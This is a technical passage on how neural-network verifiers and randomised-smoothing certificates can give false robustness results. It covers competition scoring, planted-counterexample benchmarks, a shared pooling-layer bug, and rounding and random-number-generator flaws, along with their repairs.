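This difficulty arises on a large scale in VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen verifiers and 3,373 problems in the main track. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Many of the properties are robustness around an image. Others concern, for example, networks that advise pilots how to avoid a collision, and for these "robust" below means that the property holds.

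A correct answer earns 10 points, no answer earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if it guesses right more than 15 times out of 16. But the organisers mostly don't know the correct answer. When two tools disagree, the one that answered "not robust" has to supply a counterexample, and the organisers run it through the network. If the counterexample is genuine, they penalise every tool that answered "robust". If no tool supplies one, "robust" counts as correct and earns 10 points even if it is false.

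A tool can do well on test problems without proving anything. SobolBox samples inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs, and answers "robust" if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". In 2026 it still solved all 60 problems about a controller for taxiing aircraft, as many as the best verifiers, and the organisers recorded only two wrong results for it in the whole main track.

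The table shows the incorrect results that Kaulen and colleagues recorded for the main track in 2025 and Ladner and colleagues in 2026. A dash means the tool did not compete.

| Verifier | 2025, no tolerance | 2025, small tolerance | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | – | – | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 14 |
| ACT | – | – | 10 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
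| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |

These counts combine false "robust" answers, which would inflate a VRA, with missing or invalid counterexamples, which would not, so they do not rank the tools by soundness. Agate's developer attributes its poor result partly to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. For most of the other tools, the published totals do not separate the two kinds of error.

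There are two columns for 2025 because rounding made some counterexamples genuine on one machine but not on another. The organisers therefore scored the competition twice, once without tolerance and once accepting counterexamples that missed a violation by up to 10⁻⁶. One benchmark consisted of 200 problems on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Without tolerance, the organisers credited NNV with proving 190 of these properties and α,β-CROWN with refuting 29. These add up to 219, so at least 19 properties were counted as both proved and refuted. NNV came first on this benchmark. With tolerance, NNV has exactly 19 wrong results, and its total score is 99 points lower, about what winning one benchmark is worth.

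The same thing happened on a benchmark of sentence classifiers with 1,080 problems. α,β-CROWN proved 433 properties and refuted the other 647, while SobolBox received credit for 795 "robust" answers, so at least 362 of these answers contradicted a counterexample that the organisers had also credited.

For 2026 the organisers tightened the check. The counterexample must lie exactly within the allowed inputs, and they run it on a fixed version of ONNX Runtime. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample counts against every tool that answered "robust". If the output falls short of a violation by up to 10⁻⁴, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its points and the others are not penalised. Two contradictory answers can both earn points only in these borderline cases.

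### The perfect score of 2023

In 2023 the α,β-CROWN team contributed a benchmark of vision transformers, image classifiers that cut a picture into patches and compute how much each patch should influence the others. Its 200 problems use CIFAR-10 images and an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255. To keep the problems hard, the team left out images that a simple bound-propagation method could certify. It also left out images for which a PGD attack with 1,000 random starts found a counterexample. This second filter makes sense for testing how much a verifier can prove, but it removes most of the problems that could reveal a false certificate.

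Marabou, a constraint-based verifier, reported that it had proved every property in the benchmark. Zhou and colleagues say the competition's organisers later found this result unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver. Under the competition's rules, there had been no reason to doubt the result, because no other participant could refute any of the properties.

Zhou and colleagues later ran the 2023 version of Marabou on 20 properties of small vision transformers that known counterexamples showed to be false. Marabou wrongly verified 19 of them. It also verified all 20 properties that had no known counterexample, so on these networks it behaved almost like a program that always answers "robust". Marabou's developers suspect a fault in its connection to the quadratic-programming part of Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, but nobody has established the exact cause.

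The benchmark is still in use, and the 2026 results were similar. ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, reported all 200 properties as proved. α,β-CROWN came second with 123, and the next tool proved 111. Again, no tool refuted any property, so ACT received the full 100 points for the benchmark and α,β-CROWN received 61.5. ACT may be much better on transformers, but the competition provides no way to check, and the benchmark's description says it may not reveal soundness problems. Running ACT on transformers with known counterexamples would be more informative.

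### How to plant a counterexample

Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench to supply problems with known counterexamples. They choose a counterexample first and then train a network to have it, rather than searching an existing network for one.

The program starts with random inputs of 10, 25 or 75 numbers between −1 and 1, and gives each input a random label, 0 or 1. Each network gets 20 of these inputs, ten of which get a planted counterexample. To make one, the program shifts every number in the input up or down by between 98% and 100% of the radius ε, which is 0.2 or 0.5 in the ℓ∞ norm. The counterexample therefore lies close to a corner of the box of allowed inputs, which has more than 33 million corners when the input has 25 numbers. The other ten inputs get none, so that a developer can't pass the test by assuming that every property is false.

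Training then has two conflicting aims. The network should misclassify the planted points but correctly classify everything else in the boxes, because otherwise an attack would find other counterexamples. The loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, has a separate part for each aim.

The first part is positive until the wrong class leads by 0.01, and zero after that. The usual classification loss would keep increasing the lead, and Zhou and colleagues found that a large lead makes the point easier for attacks to find. Across four settings of one architecture, an average of at most 1.2 of the ten planted points stayed hidden without this limit, compared with averages between 5.8 and 10 with it.

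The second part is adversarial training. In each pass through the data, a PGD attack searches for the worst perturbation of every input, and the network learns to classify the perturbed input correctly. This failed on its own because correcting the newest perturbation often made the network vulnerable to earlier ones again. Zhou and colleagues therefore keep the perturbations from the last 300 passes and train on all of them at once. When they kept only the last one or ten passes, no planted points stayed hidden in the same four settings.

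After 5,000 training passes, they attack the finished network much harder than during training, using PGD with 1,000 random starts and 5,000 steps as well as AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. If any attack finds a counterexample for an input, they drop that input from the set of known false properties. Of the 260 counterexamples planted in 26 networks, 206 remained after this check. The networks include fully connected networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers.

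These counterexamples are hard to find because the misclassified region around each one is tiny. For one network with 25 inputs and a radius of 0.5, Zhou and colleagues estimated that the planted counterexamples were on average 0.00026 from the nearest correctly classified point. A cube reaching that far in each direction would fill about one part in 10⁸² of the box. The misclassified region may extend further in some directions, but random sampling has practically no chance of hitting it. PGD is also unlikely to find it, because the network is trained to be robust almost everywhere else and so its gradients give little indication of where the region is.

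### Which verifiers proved false properties

Zhou and colleagues tested four verifiers with a limit of 100 seconds per property. They ran α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT in two modes, one that splits the problem by the state of individual neurons and one that splits it by ranges of the input. They ran both the 2023 and 2024 competition versions of Marabou. The table shows the share of false properties that each verifier reported as proved, omitting networks on which no verifier made this error.

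| Network (number of false properties) | α,β-CROWN, neurons / inputs | NeuralSAT, neurons / inputs | Marabou 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, ε = 0.2, 75 inputs (1) | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 0% |
| Average pooling, ε = 0.5, 25 inputs (9) | 100% / 67% | 100% / 33% | 0% |
| Tanh, ε = 0.2, 75 inputs (10) | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 100% |
| Transformer, ε = 0.2, 25 inputs (10) | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 90% |
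| Transformer, ε = 0.2, 75 inputs (10) | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 100% |

In total, the 2024 competition version of α,β-CROWN verified ten false properties in one mode and seven in the other. NeuralSAT verified ten and four in its two modes, and Marabou 2023 verified 29 of the 206 false properties. PyRAT and Marabou 2024 verified none, but neither can handle the transformers.

All the false proofs by α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT involve average pooling layers. An average pooling layer slides a window across the image and replaces the values in it with their mean. The kernel size is the width of the window, and the stride is how far the window moves at each step. The two are usually equal, so the windows lie side by side. Both verifiers compute their bounds with the auto_LiRPA library, which was written as if the stride and kernel size were always equal. When they differed, the library returned wrong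 bounds without warning.

A row of five pixels can show the effect. The pixel values are 0.3, 0.4, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3, the kernel size is 2 and the stride is 3. The first window covers pixels 1 and 2, with a mean of 0.35, and the second covers pixels 4 and 5, with a mean of 0.40. The network's margin is the second mean minus the first, which is 0.05. If every pixel may change by up to 0.1, the second mean can fall to 0.30 while the first rises to 0.45. The margin can then drop to −0.15, so the input is not robust.

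A program that assumes a stride of 2 places the second window over pixels 3 and 4, whose mean is 0.70. It calculates that this mean can't fall below 0.60 and that the lowest possible margin is 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15, so it issues a certificate. The layer has two outputs with either stride, so the sizes match and nothing crashes. The code would be correct if the stride were 2, as it is in most networks.

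A second verifier that gets its bounds from the same library also computes 0.15. This agreement adds no evidence that the bound is correct, even if the two programs come from different universities, because the same code produced both numbers. In the results above, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT agreed on all ten false proofs when both split by neurons. The developers of auto_LiRPA used the test cases to fix the error, and both verifiers have adopted the fix.

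Verifiers still commonly share code. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple verifier in the 2026 competition, also builds on auto_LiRPA. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, Bright and Vibecheck all list Gurobi as a requirement for some or all problems. Before counting a second verifier as independent confirmation, one should check which libraries and solvers it shares with the first.

### How much a passed test is worth

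The pooling error shows that a test designed to catch such bugs can miss a known one. SoundnessBench contains another average-pooling network, with 75 inputs, a radius of 0.5 and ten properties that have hidden counterexamples. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT were both using the faulty library, but neither wrongly proved any of these ten properties.

A verifier can give a false proof only if it finishes a proof, and it often runs out of time first. On the transformers and the tanh networks, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT proved none of the properties with a planted counterexample, but they also proved none of the properties without one. Their 0% on the false properties of these networks is therefore weak evidence that they are sound. The evidence is stronger for the fully connected networks, where the same tools proved between 45% and 85% of the other properties and none of the false ones.

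Zhou and colleagues also measured how large a bug has to be before the benchmark reveals it. They altered α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT so that the radius and all the ranges computed for inner layers were too small by a chosen percentage. On four small convolutional networks, this percentage had to reach between 26% and 50% before the altered verifiers proved a false property. In a second experiment, the verifiers randomly discarded some of the new subproblems in each round, and they had to discard between 38% and 45% of them before the benchmark revealed the bug.

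So a verifier that shrank its radius and inner ranges by a fifth would have passed on these four networks, probably again because the verifiers could not prove the property in 100 seconds. Once the radius shrinks by more than 2%, the planted point can lie outside the box that the verifier examines, and the property may well be true inside that box. An error of this size matters for a VRA because a certificate for 0.8ε reported as one for ε overstates the radius by a quarter.

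The benchmark's networks are small because current verifiers already have difficulty with them, and larger ones would mostly produce timeouts. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, compared with 75 in the benchmark, and a network for it may contain layer types or sizes that no SoundnessBench network has. Zhou and colleagues compare their method to testing software with simple artificial inputs, which finds many bugs even though the inputs don't resemble real use. The comparison is fair, but passing the benchmark gives little evidence that code the small networks never run is correct.

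Rounding is unlikely to explain the false proofs, even though the counterexamples lie so close to the decision boundary. Training aims to give the wrong class a lead of 0.01, whereas a single rounding in float32 changes a number near 1 by less than one part in ten million. The error that Zhou and colleagues traced came from the placement of a window, not from rounding. However, because the counterexamples are so close to the boundary, the test mainly reveals bugs large enough to push a bound past a very small violation, in networks that are otherwise robust.

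Known-answer tests also become less effective over time. The 2026 competition included a new version of SoundnessBench, proposed by the α,β-CROWN team, with two larger networks and 60 properties. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 45 of the 60, and Vibecheck for 39. Their search methods succeeded, but a verifier stops once it finds a counterexample, so the code that would have computed the bounds goes untested. Zhou and colleagues recommend retraining the networks against each new attack. The benchmark still exposes errors, since NeuralSAT had eight wrong results on it and α,β-CROWN had one, but the totals do not distinguish false proofs from invalid counterexamples.

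### Other sources of known answers

Planting a counterexample requires long training and produces only properties known to be false. The SAT ReLU benchmark, which Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester contributed to the competition, also includes properties known to be true. It starts from logical formulas made of clauses, each of which holds if at least one of its three conditions is met. Manino already knows which formulas are satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause hold. He translates each formula into a network with one hidden layer, using 1 for true and 0 for false. A clause such as "a or b or not c" can become the neuron ReLU(c − a − b), which is 0 if the clause holds and 1 if it fails. Further neurons rule out values between 0 and 1. The property to verify is that no input satisfies the formula, so it is true for the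 50 unsatisfiable formulas and false for the 50 satisfiable ones.

In 2025 α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA solved all 100 problems, while Kaulen and colleagues recorded 33 wrong results for SobolBox. In 2026 SuperSimple gave 14 wrong results and CORA gave one. The benchmark thoroughly tests how verifiers search through combinations of neuron states, but it doesn't test convolution, pooling or attention. The organisers said in both years that they would explore scoring such problems against the known answers. So far, a verifier that wrongly reports "robust" loses points only if a participant refutes the result.

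Some verifiers analyse the program code that implements a network instead of the network's mathematical description. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests such tools on 912 problems with known answers, allowing 900 seconds for each. About 3% of all the results were wrong. CBMC, a widely used checker for C programs, gave 371 correct verdicts and 121 wrong ones. All 121 were false alarms, in which it called a safe program unsafe, so they would lower a VRA. The paper also warns that a tool with no errors may have made lucky guesses if it gave few verdicts. DIVINE, for instance, gave only nine verdicts on the 912 problems, all correct.

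### Finding bugs without a known answer

Checking a verifier's intermediate results is a more sensitive test than checking its final answer. Bound propagation computes a range for each neuron, and every input in the box must produce values inside these ranges. The tester can run the network on some of these inputs and check the values against the ranges. A single value outside its range proves that the verifier is unsound, even if the property is true. In the pooling example, the faulty program gives the second mean a range from 0.60 to 0.80, but the unchanged image produces 0.40. Running the network once on that image would have exposed the error without a hidden counterexample.

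Ladner and colleagues report that ACT includes a check of this kind, based on a 2026 paper by Kaijie Liu and Yulei Sui. The check can miss a range that is slightly too narrow, because sampled inputs rarely drive a neuron to its extreme values. It also doesn't cover mistakes outside the bound computation, such as a lost subproblem or a misread answer from a solver. So even with this check, it is unclear whether ACT's perfect score on the transformers is correct.

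Another approach is to change the network without changing what it computes, as with the halving and doubling of weights that exposed the flaw in the GloRo code. The tool ReluSplitter rewrites a network into an equivalent one on which the same property is harder to prove. If a verifier proves the property for one version and refutes it for the other, one answer is wrong. A timeout on the harder version does not show whether the verifier is correct. The 2026 competition used 120 problems made from original and rewritten networks, and only Agate gave any wrong results on them.

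Fuzzing, which runs a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs, is a standard way to find bugs in other software. In *Crash-free Deductive Verifiers*, Nauta, Gerhold and Huisman (2026) applied it to tools that prove properties of ordinary programs, and their prototype found several issues in one such tool, VerCors. They recommend fuzzing because these tools are usually too large to prove correct in full, which is also true of most neural network verifiers. To find false certificates, a tester needs both randomly generated networks and a way to recognise a wrong answer, such as a planted counterexample or a neuron value outside the range the verifier computed for it.

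When a verifier fails a test, its developers have to find the cause, which is hard when the test network has thousands of neurons. DelBugV, a tool that Elsaleh and Katz published in 2023, shrinks the failing case using delta debugging. It removes part of the network, runs the verifier again, and keeps the smaller network if the error is still there. After many rounds, the developers have a small network that still triggers the bug. Zhou and colleagues point out that DelBugV can't find new bugs, since it needs a failing case first.

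The most relevant test cases for a VRA intended for publication are the certified images themselves. Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. One CIFAR-10 network with an accuracy of 83.54% had a certified accuracy of 66.04% at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, with 6.58% of the images timing out. Kaulen then entered ten images per network in the 2026 competition, chosen to cover easy and hard cases. α,β-CROWN proved 27 of the 60 properties and refuted 11. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, proved 22 and refuted 11. Neither tool had a wrong result. The check was limited, since it covered only 60 of 60,000 images and both tools use Gurobi, but few published figures have had even this much outside checking.

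## Checking a randomised smoothing certificate

A randomised smoothing certificate follows from a theorem about random noise and a count of votes, without neuron ranges or a solver that could be wrong. It can be false if the program miscounts the votes, or if the noise or classifier in use differs from the one in the theorem.

### The theorem and its assumptions

To make a noisy copy of an image x, the program adds to every pixel a separate random number from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the noise level. The smoothed classifier g gives x the class that the network, here called the base classifier f, is most likely to give to such a copy. Suppose this class has a probability of at least p, and p is above 1/2. The theorem that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* then guarantees that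 g gives the same class to every x′ whose ℓ2 distance from x is less than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ(z) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28, so a noise level of 0.5 gives a radius of 0.64. If the program also has an upper bound q on the probability of every other class, it can use the more general formula R = σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which gives the same result when q = 1 − p.

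The proof bounds how many votes the class can lose when the image moves by a distance d. Among all base classifiers that give the class a probability of p at x, the one that loses the most votes divides the space along a flat boundary at right angles to the move. Its probability for the class falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which reaches 1/2 at d = R. Since such a classifier can exist, nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone.

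The theorem holds for any f, even a random one, so rounding inside the network doesn't invalidate the certificate as long as the same network runs in deployment. But the noise must be exactly Gaussian and added exactly, and σ must be the same at x and at every x′ in the ball. Estimating p also requires that f's output for one noisy copy doesn't depend on the other copies. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives the example of a function that would produce false certificates because it returns 0 for its first million calls and 1 afterwards. A network that normalises each batch of inputs by the batch's own average during certification, as many do in training, also violates this assumption.

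### From 100,000 votes to a radius

To estimate p, the program first classifies 100 noisy copies and picks the most frequent class. It then classifies 100,000 new copies, counts the votes for that class, and computes a Clopper–Pearson bound from the count. This is a standard lower confidence bound for a proportion, and it exceeds the true probability p in at most 0.1% of runs.

Suppose all 100,000 copies get the same class. If the true probability of that class were below 0.001^(1/100,000), or 0.99993, the chance of this result would be less than 0.001. The program can therefore use p = 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.81σ. This is the largest radius it can certify with 100,000 copies, even for a network that gives every image the same class.

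| Noisy copies, all with the same class | Lower bound p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ |

The table provides a quick check of a published figure. With σ = 0.25, 100,000 copies and a failure probability of 0.001, the VRA must be zero at any radius above 0.953. Voráček and Hein's network with standard smoothing at σ = 0.25 has a certified accuracy of 46.8% at radius 0.75 and zero at radius 1, which fits this limit. A positive figure above the limit points to an error, such as σ and the radius being in different units.

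Sampling is slow, which encourages shortcuts. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet image, and *RRISE* (2026) puts the time to certify 50,000 images at over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. One shortcut is to choose the class and estimate its probability from the same votes. This favours whichever class happened to get more votes than its probability predicts. If two classes each have a probability of exactly 1/2, no positive radius is correct. The program then issues a false certificate at most 0.1% of the time with separate samples, but a single sample doubles that limit to 0.2%, because either class could get enough extra votes by chance. Having more classes hardly makes this worse, because at most two of them can have a probability near 1/2.

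Another shortcut is to keep adding copies until the radius is large enough. A Clopper–Pearson bound is valid only if the number of copies is fixed in advance, and checking it repeatedly makes it more likely to be too high at one of the checks. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) proposes confidence sequences instead. These remain valid whenever the program stops, so it can use few copies for easy images and more for difficult ones.

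*RRISE* avoids most of the sampling by training a second network to predict the votes, then uses a separate calibration set to work out how much to reduce the predicted radii. A guarantee of this kind usually holds for a stated share of inputs similar to those in the calibration set. The standard certificate's guarantee holds for each input, including one an attacker has picked, so the two failure probabilities are not comparable.

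### What a failure probability of 0.001 allows

If each certificate has a failure probability of 0.001, the expected number of false certificates is at most 0.5 among 500 certified images and at most 10 among 10,000. The true number is probably lower, because few networks resemble the worst case in the proof and an image can still be robust when the estimate of p is slightly too high.

This error is too small to affect the VRA meaningfully, but it matters to someone who needs every certificate to be true. If 500 independent certificates each fail with probability 0.001, the chance that at least one is false is 39%. Dividing the failure probability allowed for each certificate by 500 gives 99.9% confidence that all 500 are true. With 100,000 copies, this reduces the largest possible radius only from 3.81σ to 3.65σ.

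The certificate's failure probability refers to the random noise in a single run. If that probability is at most 0.1%, certifying an image ten times with different noise and keeping the largest radius may raise it to as much as 1%.

### Running the model with fewer copies

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier g, so it doesn't protect someone who runs the base network alone. But g is an ideal classifier that uses exact probabilities, which a deployed system has to estimate for each input, usually from far fewer copies than the certifier used. *Randomized Smoothing under Attack* (2022) found that the number of copies in published work ranges from 100 to 100,000.

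Cohen and colleagues provide a prediction procedure that returns a class only if its lead over the runner-up is statistically clear, and otherwise abstains. It returns a class other than g's at most 0.1% of the time. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it took 0.15 seconds per image with 100 copies but abstained on 12% of images. It abstained on 4% with 1,000 copies and on 1% with 10,000.

Those images were unaltered, and an attacker can do more damage. In the example with p = 0.9, σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.64, a change of size 0.6 can reduce the probability of the correct class to 0.53. The certificate is still true, because g would still choose that class. But a system that takes a simple majority of 100 copies would choose the wrong class about a quarter of the time. Cohen and colleagues' procedure would almost always abstain with 100 copies, and would need about 2,600 to return an answer half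 the time.

One suggestion is to certify a smaller radius within which the class keeps a clear lead. If the class must keep at least 60% of the votes, the radius in the example falls from 0.64 to 0.51, and a majority of 100 copies is wrong only about 2% of the time. A smoothed model's VRA is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many copies the deployed system uses.

### Choosing the noise level for each image

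No single noise level suits every image, because low noise limits the certified radius and high noise makes more images unrecognisable. *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2020) therefore searches for the σ that gives each image the largest radius. However, the theorem assumes that σ is the same throughout the ball around the image, and the search can choose a different σ for an altered image.

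A one-dimensional example shows how this can produce a false certificate. The base classifier assigns class A to numbers between −1 and 1 and class B to all others. The program tries two noise levels, σ = 0.3 and σ = 2, and keeps the result with the larger radius. At x = 0, the lower noise level gives class A a radius of 0.94 and the higher one gives class B a radius of 0.60, so the program certifies class A for all points within 0.94 of 0. At x = 0.5, the lower level gives class A a radius of 0.50 and the higher one gives class B a radius of 0.65. The program therefore returns B at a point where it had certified A.

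Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, concluded that three papers on input-dependent smoothing, including the original version of Alfarra and colleagues' work, claimed mathematically invalid results. Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their revised paper and add a memory that stores every input the classifier has seen, with its class and certified ball. A new input that lies in a stored ball gets that ball's class, and the program shrinks any new ball that would overlap with a ball of another class.

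They report that no such conflict occurred in their experiments, so the memory left their figures unchanged. This is weak evidence that the original certificates were true, because the inputs came from ordinary test sets, whereas an attacker would choose a second input inside the first one's ball. The memory also makes the answers depend on the order of the inputs. Súkeník and colleagues point out that a face-recognition camera at a secure building could never restart, because it would lose the memory that makes its earlier certificates true.

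Súkeník and colleagues also calculated how much σ may vary without a memory. For a CIFAR-10 image with p = 0.999, the usual method of proof can't certify any neighbour whose noise level is below 95.3% of the image's own, however close the neighbour is. For ImageNet the limit is 99.4%. The limits are this strict because images have so many pixel values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, so the length of the noise vector is almost always within a few percent of 55σ, and a base classifier could use this length to recognise the noise level and change its answer. They built a valid certificate for a σ that changes by only 1% or 2% per unit of distance. It improved on constant noise at low noise levels but was generally worse at σ = 0.5.

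*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) gives a less restrictive repair. It proves that σ may differ between images as long as it is constant within the certified ball. A second smoothed classifier picks σ from a short list, and its certificate gives a radius within which this choice can't change. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii. In the one-dimensional example, the choice of σ changes at a distance of about 0.37, so a valid radius can't exceed that. The failure probabilities of the two certificates add up, so each is allowed half of the total 0.001. The method takes about 60% more computation than standard smoothing at inference. On CIFAR-10, at radii from 0.5 to 1, it improved certified accuracy by 15.6% to 20.0% in relative terms over earlier methods with input-dependent noise.

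The same condition applies if the noise differs between pixels. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) proves a certificate for such noise that compares the original and altered images under the same noise. If a program generates the noise settings from the image, someone has to show that an altered image would get the same settings. The radius of the certified ball depends on the pixel with the least noise, so calculating it from the average noise level would overstate it.

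### Counting only the confident votes

A correction from September 2026 concerns a different change to the vote. AuditVotes, a defence that Lai and colleagues developed mainly for networks that classify graphs, also has code for images. It discards every noisy copy on which the network's confidence is 0.9 or lower, and computes the radius from each class's share of the remaining votes. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) show in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* that this radius can be too large.

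The theorem limits how fast the probability of a fixed event can change as the image moves. One such event is that the program keeps a copy and f gives it class A. The share of class A among the kept copies is the probability of this event divided by the probability of keeping a copy, which also changes as the image moves. If the program discards nine copies out of ten and class A gets 90% of the rest, the theorem applies to a probability of 0.09, not 0.9.

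Khilji and colleagues give an example with a single number as input and σ = 1. The program discards noisy copies between −1 and 1, and assigns class 0 to those below −1 and class 1 to those above 1. At x = −0.1, 18.4% of all copies are below −1 and 13.6% are above 1. Class 0 therefore has 57.6% of the kept votes, which would give a radius of 0.19. But by symmetry the answer changes at 0, which is 0.1 away. Putting the shares of all copies, 18.4% and 13.6%, into the general formula gives a radius of exactly 0.1.

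They then tested the released AuditVotes network with σ = 0.25 and 10,000 copies per image. The table shows the VRA at a radius of 0.5, including on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set with the same classes.

| Calculation | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-10.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| With filter, as a share of kept copies (unsound) | 60.07 | 44.14 |
| With filter, as a share of all copies | 32.02 | 17.52 |
| Without filter | 39.17 | 23.95 |

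The filter appeared to raise verified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 21 points, but a sound calculation showed a drop of 7 points. Some of the images that lost their certificates may still be robust. For a different filter with a special shape, Khilji and colleagues proved a tighter certificate that covered 892 of 2,000 images at radius 0.2, compared with 725 for the simple correction.

They also searched for counterexamples to the unsound certificates on 128 images, chosen without looking at the network's output. For 12 images, they confirmed that the answer changed inside the claimed radius. A failure probability of 0.001 would produce at most 0.13 false certificates among 128 on average. The correction needs no further runs of the network, since the program only has to include the discarded copies in the total.

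### Rounding the noise

Even a program that follows the standard procedure can issue false certificates, because computers don't add the noise exactly. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds noise to 8.24 and the result is close to zero, that result must be a multiple of 0.01, because both numbers had only two decimal places. A noisy value of 0.123 could therefore have come from 0 but not from 8.24. Rounding reveals information about the original pixel value, and the base classifier can use it.

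Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein had reported signs of false smoothing certificates from rounding earlier in 2022, and Voráček and Hein constructed extreme cases. Voráček and Hein's simplest base classifier returns 1 if (x − a) + a equals x, and 0 otherwise. Without rounding, it would always return 1. With a = 210/255 and σ = 0.5, all 100,000 noisy copies of a get class 1, and the Clopper–Pearson bound gives a certified radius of 1.9. The input 0 is 0.82 away, inside that radius, but only 46% of its noisy copies get class 1, so the smoothed classifier gives it class 0.

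The proof fails because it relies on overlap between the noisy copies of x and x′. In real arithmetic, any noisy copy of x could also be a noisy copy of x′, so the votes at x are evidence about the votes at x′. Rounding removes a little of this overlap at each pixel, and the effect multiplies across thousands of pixels. Voráček and Hein estimate that, for a typical CIFAR-10 image, some other image differs by at most two brightness steps at any pixel yet shares only about one in five million of its noisy copies.

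Voráček and Hein combined their test over all pixels to build a classifier with a certified accuracy of 100% at radius 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, grouped into two classes. Each of these images has a counterexample within a distance of 1. The classifier needs only linear layers and ReLU. They warn that a dishonest company could combine this classifier with a normal network and use it only near the images of a known test set, which would give the product excellent but false certificates.

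Voráček and Hein's repair rounds every noisy pixel to a whole number of brightness steps before it reaches the network. Rounding after adding the noise in the usual way would not fully fix the problem, because the software that generates Gaussian numbers makes rounding errors too. They therefore compute the probability of each whole-number change in high-precision arithmetic, then use random 64-bit integers to choose the changes directly. Across 100,000 noisy copies of an ImageNet image, the chance that even one pixel differs from a correct sample is below 0.000004.

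Drawing the noise takes longer this way, but the program can draw it once and reuse it for every image. With reuse, certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 9.87 seconds, up from 9.82 with the original method. Drawing new noise each time took 31.70 seconds. Reuse doesn't change the expected number of false certificates, but it makes several certificates more likely to be wrong at once. The deployed model must also include the rounding step, because the certificate covers the network with that step.

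On 500 test images and four ordinary networks, the sound and standard methods gave certified accuracies within 0.4 percentage points of each other, and neither was always higher. Rounded noise has therefore probably not distorted published figures for honestly trained networks. The repair is still worthwhile for images because it adds almost no overhead and prevents the deliberate attack. Inputs whose values do not come in whole-number steps need a more complicated version.

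### Random number generators

The repair still assumes that the random integers are truly random. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) examines what happens when an attacker has tampered with the source of randomness. Its simpler attack replaces Gaussian noise with noise from a different distribution, which a statistical test can easily detect. For instance, if too much of the noise is close to zero, the network classifies mostly clean images and its votes agree more than they should.

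The second attack by Dahiya and colleagues is harder to notice. NumPy, a widely used Python library, makes Gaussian numbers from random 64-bit integers. It uses the lowest eight bits to choose a slice of the bell curve, the next bit for the sign, and the rest for the position within the slice. The attack changes only one bit in every 64 inside the generator. This can misstate robustness by a factor of up to 81, in either direction, and the altered generator still passed the randomness tests of the US standards institute NIST with their default settings.

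This was deliberate sabotage, and it doesn't show that ordinary generators distort smoothing results. Such an attack matters when someone else supplies the certification software or the machine that runs it. Checking the Gaussian numbers as well as the raw bits would catch a crude change in the shape of their distribution. A stronger check is to certify a sample of the images again on another machine with a different generator, such as PyTorch's, and compare the vote counts. With 100,000 copies, chance should make them differ by no more than about one percentage point.

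## Controlling rounding in the certifier's own calculation

Even when its theorem is true and its code has no errors, a certifier can return a radius that is slightly too large because computers round intermediate results. Sound arithmetic in the certifier prevents this, but rounding inside the network needs a separate bound.

### A correct formula with a false result

A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight, adds the products and a constant b, and chooses one of two classes by the sign of the total. Its decision boundary is flat, so the distance from an input x to the boundary has an exact formula, the margin divided by the length of the weight vector:

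R = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

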